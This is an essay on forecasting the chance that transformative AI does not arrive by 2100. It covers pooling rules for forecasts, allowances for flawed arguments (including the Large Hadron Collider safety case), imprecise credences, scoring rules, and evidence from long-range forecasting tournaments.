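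Even when the final number is unreliable, the list can show where people disagree. Two forecasters who give 41% and 80% for arrival by 2100 may find that they agree about war and regulation but differ mainly over the cost of running AI.

### Forecasters who disagree

Suppose three forecasters have each combined their obstacles and steps into one estimate of the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2100, and their estimates are 1%, 5% and 40%. One of the three common ways to pool these estimates uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

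| Rule | Calculation | Pooled chance of non-arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1% + 5% + 40%) / 3 | 15.3% |
| Median | The middle answer | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Cube root of (1/99 × 5/95 × 40/60) = 0.071, converted back to a probability | 6.6% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one forecaster has the right model of the world and each is equally likely to be that person. *Average probabilities, not log odds* favours this rule. In its example, someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

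Davidson's weighted mix of models follows the same logic, with weights that change as evidence comes in. Suppose two models start with equal weight, one giving a 50% chance that AGI would not exist by 2020 and the other 25%. AGI did not exist by then, so the first model's weight rises to two-thirds.

The median ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. It would still be 5% if the highest answer were 90% instead of 40%. This protects the result against a careless or dishonest forecaster, but it also loses information if the forecaster with the highest estimate noticed something the others missed.

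The geometric mean of odds treats each forecast as a summary of evidence. The discussion *aggregating forecasts* illustrates it with two forecasters who give an 80% and a 99% chance of rain. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, and the geometric mean is about 20 to 1, or 95.2%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 89.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives a confident forecaster a lot of influence, since moving from 98% to 99% requires about as much evidence as moving from 50% to 67%.

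The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very small probabilities. If the most confident of our three forecasters changes her answer from 1% to 0.01%, the pooled probability falls from 6.6% to 1.5%, while the arithmetic mean falls only from 15.3% to 15.0%. If she answers 0%, the pooled odds are zero whatever the others think.

The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose all three forecasters learn something that is twice as likely if transformative AI won't arrive by 2100 as if it will. Each forecaster's odds double, so the pooled odds double too, which raises the pooled probability from 6.6% to 12.4%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 22.9% and pooling first gives 26.6%. But someone who thinks only one forecaster is right should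 also give more weight to whoever most expected the evidence, as Davidson does with his models, and then both orders give 26.6%.

Research on past forecasts has generally favoured the geometric mean of odds. *Aggregating forecasts* cites Allard and colleagues for the theoretical case and Satopää and colleagues for the empirical one. The rules give similar results unless the forecasts are far apart or extreme; for 40%, 50% and 60%, all three give 50%. Most of the evidence comes from questions that were settled fairly soon, and nobody has yet been able to test the rules on forecasts for 2100.

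Some researchers also extremise the pooled forecast, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain why with an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Ten advisers each tell a president that a raid has a 70% chance of success. If they all rely on the same report, he should also put the chance at 70%, but if one has satellite images, another has decoded messages and a third has an informant, he should combine their evidence and be more confident than any of them. In a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies, Tetlock found that extremising made group forecasts more accurate. A good formula might turn a group's 30% into 15% or 10%.

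Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use extremising to argue for lower estimates of AGI by 2043. Applied to forecasts for 2100, it would instead raise the probability of arrival. Turning 30% into 15% roughly squares the odds, and the same operation turns LEAP's 20% for non-arrival into about 6%. But extremising is justified only if the experts have different information, and people who forecast AI for 2100 have mostly read the same papers and seen the same test results. They seem to disagree mainly about which model of progress to trust, which is a reason to prefer the mean without extremising.

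LEAP and the XPT report median forecasts. If five panellists put the probability of non-arrival at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, the median would be 20% and the mean 25%. So choosing between the median and the mean probably matters less for the overall probability than for the small probabilities that make it up.

Pooling forecasters' answers for each obstacle before combining the obstacles can give a badly wrong total. Suppose three forecasters consider the same three obstacles, and each gives a different one a 20% chance of preventing transformative AI by 2100 and the other two a 1% chance each. If the obstacles are independent, all three forecasters put the total chance of non-arrival at 21.6%. Yet the median for every obstacle is 1%, and combining these medians gives only 3.0%. A survey should therefore ask each person for a total and pool the totals.

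## How much probability should be kept for being wrong?

A forecaster can apply the rules for combining obstacles and pooling forecasts correctly and still be badly wrong if the reasoning behind her numbers is faulty. If she gives non-arrival a probability of 2%, she also has to ask how likely she is to have made a mistake, and what probability she would give it if she had.

### Kinds of uncertainty

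Uncertainty about non-arrival has at least six sources:

- Chance events, such as whether a war over Taiwan wrecks the chip industry. Even someone who knew the yearly risk exactly couldn't say whether it will happen.
- Unknown parameters. Carlsmith thinks that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably match the brain, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a figure at least 100,000 times higher.
- The choice of model. Davidson's count of failed attempts leaves 80% for non-arrival, and Cotra's estimate of the computing power required leaves 22%.
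- Flawed arguments. Van Rooij and colleagues published a proof that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning, and Guerzhoy then found that one of its terms changes meaning halfway through.
- Unclear concepts. In 2100, AI might run most offices and laboratories while the economy grows at its usual 3% a year. People could agree on every fact about that world and still disagree about whether AI had transformed it.
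- Possibilities nobody has listed. Few people in 1990 would have named chips for video games as a cause of fast progress in AI, and an obstacle of the 2060s may be just as hard to name now.

Joe Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's report, couldn't think of an obvious factor it had left out. He was still willing to bet that there were some, and guessed that ten smart people looking together would find more. Davidson agreed that his report probably missed some.

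Forecasters have standard ways to handle the first three kinds. They can give chance events a yearly probability, draw unknown parameters at random from a range, and weight rival models. A flawed argument is harder to account for because, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in an essay on forecasts of existential risk from AI, a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong.

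### The probability that an argument is sound

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader shouldn't simply adopt that number, because it is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

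P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, and the report gives only this term. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also only one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, which brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

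A one-in-a-thousand chance that this report is wrong may be too low. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Even in hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose.

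Risk analysts usually distinguish uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about its parameters. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, because it leaves out slips in the calculation and failures of the background theory. They ask separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model applies it well, and whether the calculation is right, and they give examples of each kind of failure:

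- In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out the reactions of one form of lithium.
- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside.

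Forecasts of AI can fail in the same three ways. Checking can catch slips in calculation, and Davidson had a colleague check his calculations. Kelvin's kind of error is the most worrying for forecasts to 2100, because checking could not have revealed it at the time.

### The collider

The paper's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to start up in 2008. Some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself.

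Physicists had answered similar fears about an older American accelerator by pointing to cosmic rays. Collisions at least as violent happen in nature all the time, and the Moon and stars have survived them. One analysis, which took about 30 steps, put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to bound.

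The reasoning did have a gap. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, under one in a trillion a year, but by then the accelerator had been running for five years on the basis of a flawed argument.

The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments that black holes made at the new collider would not endanger the Earth, each designed to work if the previous one failed. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm. If they neither evaporate nor keep a charge, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would already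 have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

Ord and colleagues think the three arguments together are much stronger than any one of them, but still not strong enough. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must stay below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15%. Ord and colleagues found no good argument for a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

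A reasonable reply is that 0.15% is quite high for this purpose. Most flaws in a safety report leave its conclusion true, as the one Tegmark and Bostrom found did. For the Earth to be in danger, physicists would have to be wrong in one particular direction. The collider has since run for years without destroying anything, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides thought this was by far the most likely outcome.

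### Applying the formula to non-arrival

Suppose a forecaster has an argument that gives non-arrival a probability of 2%. She has extrapolated the growth in computing power, say, and concluded that only a collapse of civilisation could stop transformative AI. She thinks the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and if it isn't, she would fall back on 40%. Her overall probability is:

0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 40% = 1.8% + 4.0% = 5.8%

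With a fallback of 80%, which is Davidson's estimate from the history of AI research, it is:

0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 80% = 1.8% + 8.0% = 9.8%

The fallback accounts for 4.0 of the 5.8 percentage points in the first case and 8.0 of the 9.8 in the second, even though she may have spent far less time choosing it than working on the argument. The table shows the total for other choices when the argument gives 2%.

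| Chance that the argument is sound | Fallback 20% | Fallback 40% | Fallback 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| 70% | 7.4% | 13.4% | 25.4% |
| 50% | 11% | 21% | 41% |

The fallback is what she would believe if she learned that her argument was flawed but still knew everything else she knows now. Davidson's 80% therefore looks too high, because it is an estimate for someone who ignores everything AI systems can do, and she would still know what they can do if she were wrong about computing power. LEAP's 20% may be too low, because the panellists probably rely partly on the same argument.

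Her fallback probability also depends on how the argument fails. If she made an arithmetic mistake, the right answer is probably still near 2%. If the whole field has misunderstood what general intelligence requires, she might give non-arrival 78%. If the two kinds of flaw are equally likely, her fallback should be about 40%.

She can also run the calculation backwards to find the chance that the argument is unsound. If she accepts the argument for 2% but agrees with LEAP's experts that non-arrival has a 20% probability, a fallback of 80% implies a 23% chance that the argument is unsound. A fallback of 40% implies a 47% chance, which is high enough that she should question using the argument at all.

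Allowing for error moves an estimate towards the fallback, the probability you would give if the argument were wrong, so it can lower the probability of non-arrival as well as raise it. A sceptic whose argument gives 90%, who is 70% sure of it and whose fallback is also 40%, should say 75%. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives an example in which the estimate doesn't move. Bob has bought a lottery ticket. The lottery may be rigged, which would make the usual calculation of his chances wrong, but nobody has more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance of winning stays the same.

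### Counting an error twice

Before adding an allowance for error, a forecaster has to check that her number doesn't already contain one. Cotra's 22%, for instance, includes about 3 points for the possibility that transformative AI needs more computation than any of her anchors implies. Suppose a forecaster worries about exactly this, so she gives the model a 10% chance of being unsound and falls back on 80%:

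0.90 × 22% + 0.10 × 80% = 27.8%

She has counted the same worry twice. If she first removes the 3 points, the rest of the model gives about 19.6% (19 out of 97), and the total is 25.6%. Or she can keep the 22% and use the formula only for flaws that Cotra's reserve doesn't cover, such as a mistaken forecast of computing prices.

Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* already gives some weight to AGI being impossible. A forecaster who falls back on its 80% probability of no AGI by 2100, then adds more for impossibility in the futures that figure already covers, counts impossibility twice.

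Survey answers are the hardest case, because nobody knows how much allowance for error they already include. LEAP's experts presumably allowed for their own mistakes when they gave AGI 80% rather than 95%. Applying the formula to their 20% for non-arrival, with a 10% chance of error and a fallback of 80%, would raise it to 26% without any new reason. The formula makes more sense for a model's output than for a considered opinion.

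### A proof that is probably wrong

The formula also limits how much an impossibility proof can matter. If a sound proof showed that transformative AI is impossible, non-arrival would be certain. Suppose a forecaster gives non-arrival 20% before reading such a proof, and then judges the proof 5% likely to be sound:

0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 20% = 24%

The proof adds 4 points. If she had started at 2%, it would have added 4.9. The increase is always 5% of the probability she had given to arrival, so it can never be more than 5 points.

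In practice it should usually be less, because even a sound proof might not rule out transformative AI. Lucas's argument could be sound and still leave machines able to do nearly all useful work. If a sound version of the proof has only an even chance of ruling out transformative AI, the 4 points fall to 2.

Several such proofs also shouldn't be counted as independent evidence when they share a premise. Landgrebe and Smith, like van Rooij and colleagues, hold that what humans do is too complex for a machine to learn from examples. If that is false, both arguments are much weaker.

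### Is a few per cent the minimum?

These calculations suggest a rule of thumb that nothing about AI in 2100 should be given a probability below a few per cent. The rule holds up fairly well for non-arrival as a whole. The most favourable case for a confident forecaster is an argument that, if sound, rules out non-arrival. If her fallback is a 40% chance of non-arrival when the argument is unsound, she must be more than 92.5% sure that it is sound to get below 3%, more than 97.5% sure to get below 1%, and more than 99.75% sure to get below 0.1%. The gap in the physicists' safety argument went unnoticed for five years, even though they were working with a far better theory than anyone has of AI.

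She can still get lower if she has several arguments that don't depend on each other. Suppose she has two, each giving 2% and each 90% likely to be sound. If their flaws are independent, both fail only 1% of the time, and the total is:

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40% = 2.4%

If both arguments assume that computing power will keep growing, they will often fail together. If they fail together 5% of the time, the total is 3.9%. Most published arguments for arrival this century make a similar assumption, so a forecaster who has read ten of them has far fewer than ten independent reasons to expect it.

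A minimum of a few per cent is reasonable only for broad outcomes, though, because it can't hold for every specific claim. Transformative AI could first arrive in any of the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. If each year got at least 3%, the probabilities would add up to at least 222%. They can't add up to more than 100%, so the average year gets at most about 1.4%, and a scenario that also specifies the country, the company and the method will usually deserve far less.

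### Avoiding near-certainty

A weaker principle is to assign probabilities of 0% or 100% only to claims that are logically false or true. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a forecaster's odds. If she gives non-arrival a 1% probability, her odds are 1 to 99. Evidence that is a hundred times as likely if transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2100 as if it does would raise that probability to about 50%. If she gives non-arrival 0%, her odds are zero, and no evidence can raise them. She would still have to expect transformative AI by 2100 even if there were no sign of it on the last day of 2099.

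Under the logarithmic score, which the forecasting site Metaculus uses, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, and no later success can make up for it.

But Cromwell's rule requires only that non-arrival get a probability above zero, so one in a billion would satisfy it. Justifying 2% or 5% takes evidence about how often confident people are wrong. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and had them state the odds that their answers were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only about three-quarters of the time.

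These were ordinary volunteers answering awkward questions, and trained forecasters do better. Very small probabilities can also be sound, and Ord and colleagues point out that nobody could run a lottery without trusting them. But lottery operators know exactly how the draw works. A forecaster who is 99% sure about AI in 2100 is more like the volunteers, because she gets no feedback on such questions.

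A track record would not show whether a forecaster is right to give such low probabilities, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better. So nobody will find out if someone habitually gives 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance. This matters little for a total of 20%, but more for small components such as the chance that AGI is impossible.

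### Do claims have to earn their few per cent?

In December 2025, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to a habit of giving bold claims a small but respectable probability without new evidence. He was writing about longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be among our highest priorities. Some arguments for longtermism assume that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low for perhaps a million years or more. Thorstad thinks this assumption is unlikely and poorly supported. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell had replied that if the future could be astronomically valuable, even a 1% chance that the assumption is true makes protecting humanity enormously valuable on average.

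Thorstad answers that if bold claims got 1% by default, so would the hypothesis that in the future everyone will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Countless rival hypotheses would get 1% too. They can't all be true, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. Thorstad would readily give the carol hypothesis a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He thinks a strong claim about the far future starts with a trivial probability, and only evidence can raise it.

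Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. His 1% was an illustration, and his point was that one shouldn't pick the most likely model and ignore the others. On the main issue, he replied that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default and make everyone else provide the evidence. Chappell calls doing so "stacking the deck". He also argued that someone who dismisses a claim with great confidence must defend that confidence, and that refusing to give a claim any probability amounts to giving it zero.

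Much of this dispute doesn't apply to non-arrival. Thorstad and Chappell disagree about whether a probability is tiny or merely small, which matters to them because they multiply it by an astronomical value. In a forecast for 2100, the difference between one in a million and one in a billion has no comparable consequence.

Thorstad's counting argument also needs many rivals. Here there are only two, arrival by 2100 and non-arrival, and one of them has to happen, so they can't both be trivially improbable. Non-arrival is also less specific than the carols, since it could result from any one of a ban, a collapse, a missing idea, a long stall, AI having too little effect on the economy, or something nobody has thought of. The evidence for it includes seventy years of failed attempts to build AGI. Arrival is just as broad, since any method, company or country would do, and AI's recent progress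 is evidence for it.

Thorstad's argument applies fully to the individual reasons for non-arrival. One team in the XPT suggested that we may live in a simulation in which AGI cannot be built. One could just as well suggest a simulation whose designers want to watch AGI appear before 2050. Without evidence for either, the two possibilities roughly cancel out, and a forecaster who gave the first a few percentage points because it can't be excluded would make the mistake he describes.

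Chappell's point applies to extreme estimates. Someone who puts non-arrival at 0.1% must be nearly certain that no ban, disaster or scientific difficulty will hold AI back for 74 years, while someone who puts it at 99% must be nearly certain that nobody will build transformative AI in that time. Both estimates need much more argument than 10% or 30% does.

### One number or a range?

The 5.8% from the worked example is far more precise than the forecaster's estimates justify. If she can only narrow the chance that her argument is sound to between 80% and 95%, and her fallback probability to between 20% and 80%, the result can be anywhere from 2.9% to 17.6%.

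Some philosophers think she should then report only the range. An imprecise credence is a degree of belief that covers a range instead of a single point. Elga presents the case for imprecise credences in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* before arguing against them. A stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nothing in the evidence seems to favour 30% over 50% as the probability that the next thing will be toothpaste, so it may be more honest to say "10% to 80%". This is different from merely having little evidence. Someone who has no idea whether the number of people born in 1984 was odd or even can still say 50%, because the two cases are symmetrical.

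In the more developed versions of imprecise probability, a person's belief is a set of probability functions, each of which gives every claim a precise number. If non-arrival ranges from 10% to 40% across the set, arrival ranges from 60% to 90%, and the two add up to 100% within each function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) says such models have a long history and a growing following.

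Reviewers of Davidson's report raised this objection against his forecast. Halpern wrote that he was "not comfortable" with using a single probability measure here. Such a measure gives heads 50% whether one knows that a coin is fair or knows nothing about it, although these are very different states of mind. Two other reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, complained that his final figure of 7.3% for AGI by 2036 was far too precise for such vague inputs. They also suggested that the evidence might not permit any exact number.

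Halpern's alternative is to keep several probability functions, each with a weight, and choose the option with the smallest weighted regret. Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded. Davidson replied with a toy example in which someone decides whether to invest in AI safety:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
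| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose someone deciding whether to invest has five equally weighted probability functions. AGI is far away on four of them and near on the fifth. If she averages them, investing is worth 3/5 and not investing is worth 1, so she shouldn't invest. But her regret is at most 1 if she invests and can be 2 if she doesn't, so under Halpern's rule she should invest. Her decision can therefore depend on whether she averages the functions or keeps them separate.

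Elga objects that a range of credences permits foolish choices. Suppose a forecaster's credence that transformative AI will not arrive by 2100 is 10% to 40%, and someone offers to sell her a ticket for 20 cents that pays a dollar if it does not arrive by then. At the low end of her range the ticket is worth only 10 cents, so she may refuse. The same person then offers to buy such a ticket from her for 25 cents. At the high end of her range it is worth 40 cents, so she may refuse again. Had she accepted both offers, she would have made 5 cents whatever happened. A forecaster with a precise credence would accept at least one of them, because she would buy if her credence were above 20% and sell if it were below 25%.

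Defenders of ranges can reply that a sensible person takes the first offer into account when considering the second, and that a better decision rule would require this. They have more trouble defending the endpoints, because a forecaster who can't justify 20% over 23% will find it no easier to justify a range that ends at 40% rather than 45%.

### Should anyone give a number at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and doubt that such numbers mean much, at least as a basis for public policy. They know of only three ways to support a probability. A forecaster can count similar past cases, as car insurers do. She can derive it from a trusted theory, as astronomers do in part when they estimate the risk from asteroids. Or she can offer her own judgement, which they call a guess unless one of the other two supports it. They find no similar cases and no such theory for human extinction caused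 by AI. The guesses also differ widely. In the XPT, the top quarter of AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, at least a hundred times what the bottom quarter of superforecasters gave.

The objection is weaker for non-arrival than for extinction. Inventors and scientists have attempted many ambitious things, and some failed, so there are past cases to count even if none is very similar. Davidson gets a 7% to 33% chance of AGI by 2100 from his four reference classes, a factor of about five, before he allows for the growth in research effort. When Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried the same approach for extinction caused by AGI by 2070, he got anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of more than 1,600. Forecasters also disagree less about non-arrival. Those asked about AGI or transformative AI in general terms put the probability of non-arrival between 13% and 33%.

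However, there is no trusted theory of non-arrival. Estimates like Cotra's assume that AGI would need roughly as much computation as a brain, and Narayanan and Kapoor call this assumption far more tenuous than anything in the study of asteroids. They are right, which is a good reason to distrust the difference between 20% and 25%, but a much weaker reason to distrust the difference between 20% and 1%.

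The usual reply is that people have to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineers who warned against launching had no large statistical trials to draw on, but somebody still had to choose whether to launch. Such decisions have to rely on rough and contested probabilities. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities are useful even for unique events, and can be useful for policy. She works for Metaculus, which collects such forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government, unlike a private investor acting on a hunch, owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom.

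A range of probabilities is enough for some decisions, but others require a single number. Suppose a country can put $1 billion into a pension reserve that will be worth $8 billion, in today's money, if people still live on wages and savings in 2100, and nothing if AI has transformed the economy by then. The reserve is worth having if the probability of non-arrival is above 12.5%. A minister whose range is 10% to 40% can't decide from the range alone, and if she doesn't choose a number, the country has no reserve, just as if she had chosen one below 12.5%. If the reserve would be worth $20 billion, the threshold falls to 5%, and the reserve is worth having at every probability in her range.

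## How can a forecast for 2100 be checked before 2100?

A prediction that transformative AI will arrive this century could be confirmed in any year, but a prediction that it won't can't be confirmed until the end of 2100. Even then, the outcome is a single event and provides little evidence about who forecast well.

Suppose one forecaster gives non-arrival by 2100 a probability of 2% and another gives it 20%, so they give arrival 98% and 80%. If transformative AI arrives by then, that outcome favours the first forecaster by a factor of about 1.2 (0.98/0.80). If it doesn't, the outcome favours the second by a factor of 10 (0.20/0.02). An observer who initially trusted them equally would put 55% on the first having the better model after an arrival, and 91% on the second after a non-arrival.

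The usual scoring rules reflect the same imbalance. A Brier score is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. For non-arrival, the scores are:

| | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| It does not arrive | 0.96 | 0.64 |

If 20% is the right probability, the forecaster who says 20% has a better score on average than the bolder forecaster (0.16 compared with 0.19), but she still scores worse in the four cases out of five where transformative AI arrives. Twelve independent questions of this kind, all ending in arrival, would favour the bolder forecaster by a factor of about 11, but the forecast for 2100 provides only one.

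Checking forecasts before 2100 is also biased toward forecasters who gave arrival a high probability. Only the arrival of transformative AI can settle the question before then, so only those forecasters can be proved right early.

### How well do people forecast decades ahead?

One could instead ask how accurate long-range forecasts have been on other subjects. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them.

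Many past forecasts were too vague to score. A forecast from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether a program that does well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration. Muehlhauser rarely found a simple baseline for comparison, such as continuing the current trend, so he couldn't tell hard questions from easy ones. As far as he could tell, the organisers of even the best-known forecasting exercises never checked the results, so the participants had little reason to try hard.

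Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with much shorter time horizons. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified many superforecasters, ran for one to six months. The time horizon of a forecast for 2100 is about 150 times as long as six months.

The best evidence on longer periods comes from Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that could not be fully checked until 2022. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

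Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of about 20 possible nuclear powers would declare itself one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group answered similar questions about 40 possible border changes and secessions. The table shows the results for 25 years.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible changes that happened | 12% | 23% |
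| Specialists' Brier score | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Generalists' Brier score | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Score for always giving the true share | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Score for always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Specialists' average probability for changes that happened | 72% | 37% |
| Specialists' average probability for changes that did not | 9% | 14% |

The nuclear specialists clearly knew something about the world 25 years ahead, even though they spent only about a minute on each country. Even on borders, both groups forecast better than someone would who knew in advance how many changes there would be but not which ones.

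Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading much into this. They deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, the period was fairly calm, and the samples were very small. The answer scale went up in steps of 10 points, and 65% of all answers were zero.

AI is a harder subject in most of these respects. A country that wants a bomb needs years of work that others can often see, and by 1997 there was half a century of cases to learn from. Nobody has seen transformative AI arrive, and the systems that forecasters are judging change within months. AI forecasting probably has more in common with the border questions, where no well-established theory helped the specialists. When Tetlock and colleagues extended their curves beyond 25 years, the border forecasts stopped being more accurate than a constant guess of 50% just after the 50-year mark,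 and 2100 is 74 years away.

Forecasts about nuclear war made in 1997 are a warning to anyone who gives non-arrival a very low probability. Nuclear specialists gave an average 5% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, and generalists gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73. Both groups' scores depended on a single run of history, and we can't tell from one run whether the true risk was 5%, 13% or one in a million.

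Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether each person's forecasts were consistent with one another, which can be done without waiting for the outcomes. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 67% chance of happening in 25 years (1 − 0.8⁵). Most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate.

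Anyone can run this check on a forecast for 2100 today. The LEAP experts' median answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. With a constant yearly chance from 2027 on, the probability before 2100 would be:

1 − 0.60^(73/24) = 79%

One group of forecasters gave 80% by 2100, almost exactly what a constant yearly chance would produce given their forecast for an earlier date. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. A constant yearly chance would have produced about 47% by 2100, so they must have expected the yearly chance to rise. Neither pattern is a mistake in itself, and forecasts that are consistent with each other can still all be wrong.

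### The record on AI

Early predictions of human-level AI were often far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The record of AGI predictions is a biased sample. Only predictions with early dates can be checked so far, and all of them have failed because AGI (on most definitions) hasn't arrived. These failures show that people who expected AGI by 1985 or 2000 were wrong, but they are much weaker evidence against predictions of AGI by 2100.

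AI researchers now give earlier dates for machines that can do every task. Hadshar reports that respondents to the first AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2061. In the 2024 round, that date was 2042. It is too early to call 2061 an error, but a 19-year shift over eight years suggests that progress surprised the field.

Scored questions show the same surprise. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts from 2022. On four AI questions, the participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

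| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row, by factors of 2.2 to 3.7. All four results depended on how fast language models would improve, so someone who misjudged that would miss on every row. The evidence is therefore probably closer in strength to that of a single question. Multiplying the four factors, which would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1, would be valid only if the results were independent.

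But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply too cautious about new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

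Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but individually they did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Group medians were considerably more accurate than individuals but still did not beat trend extension.

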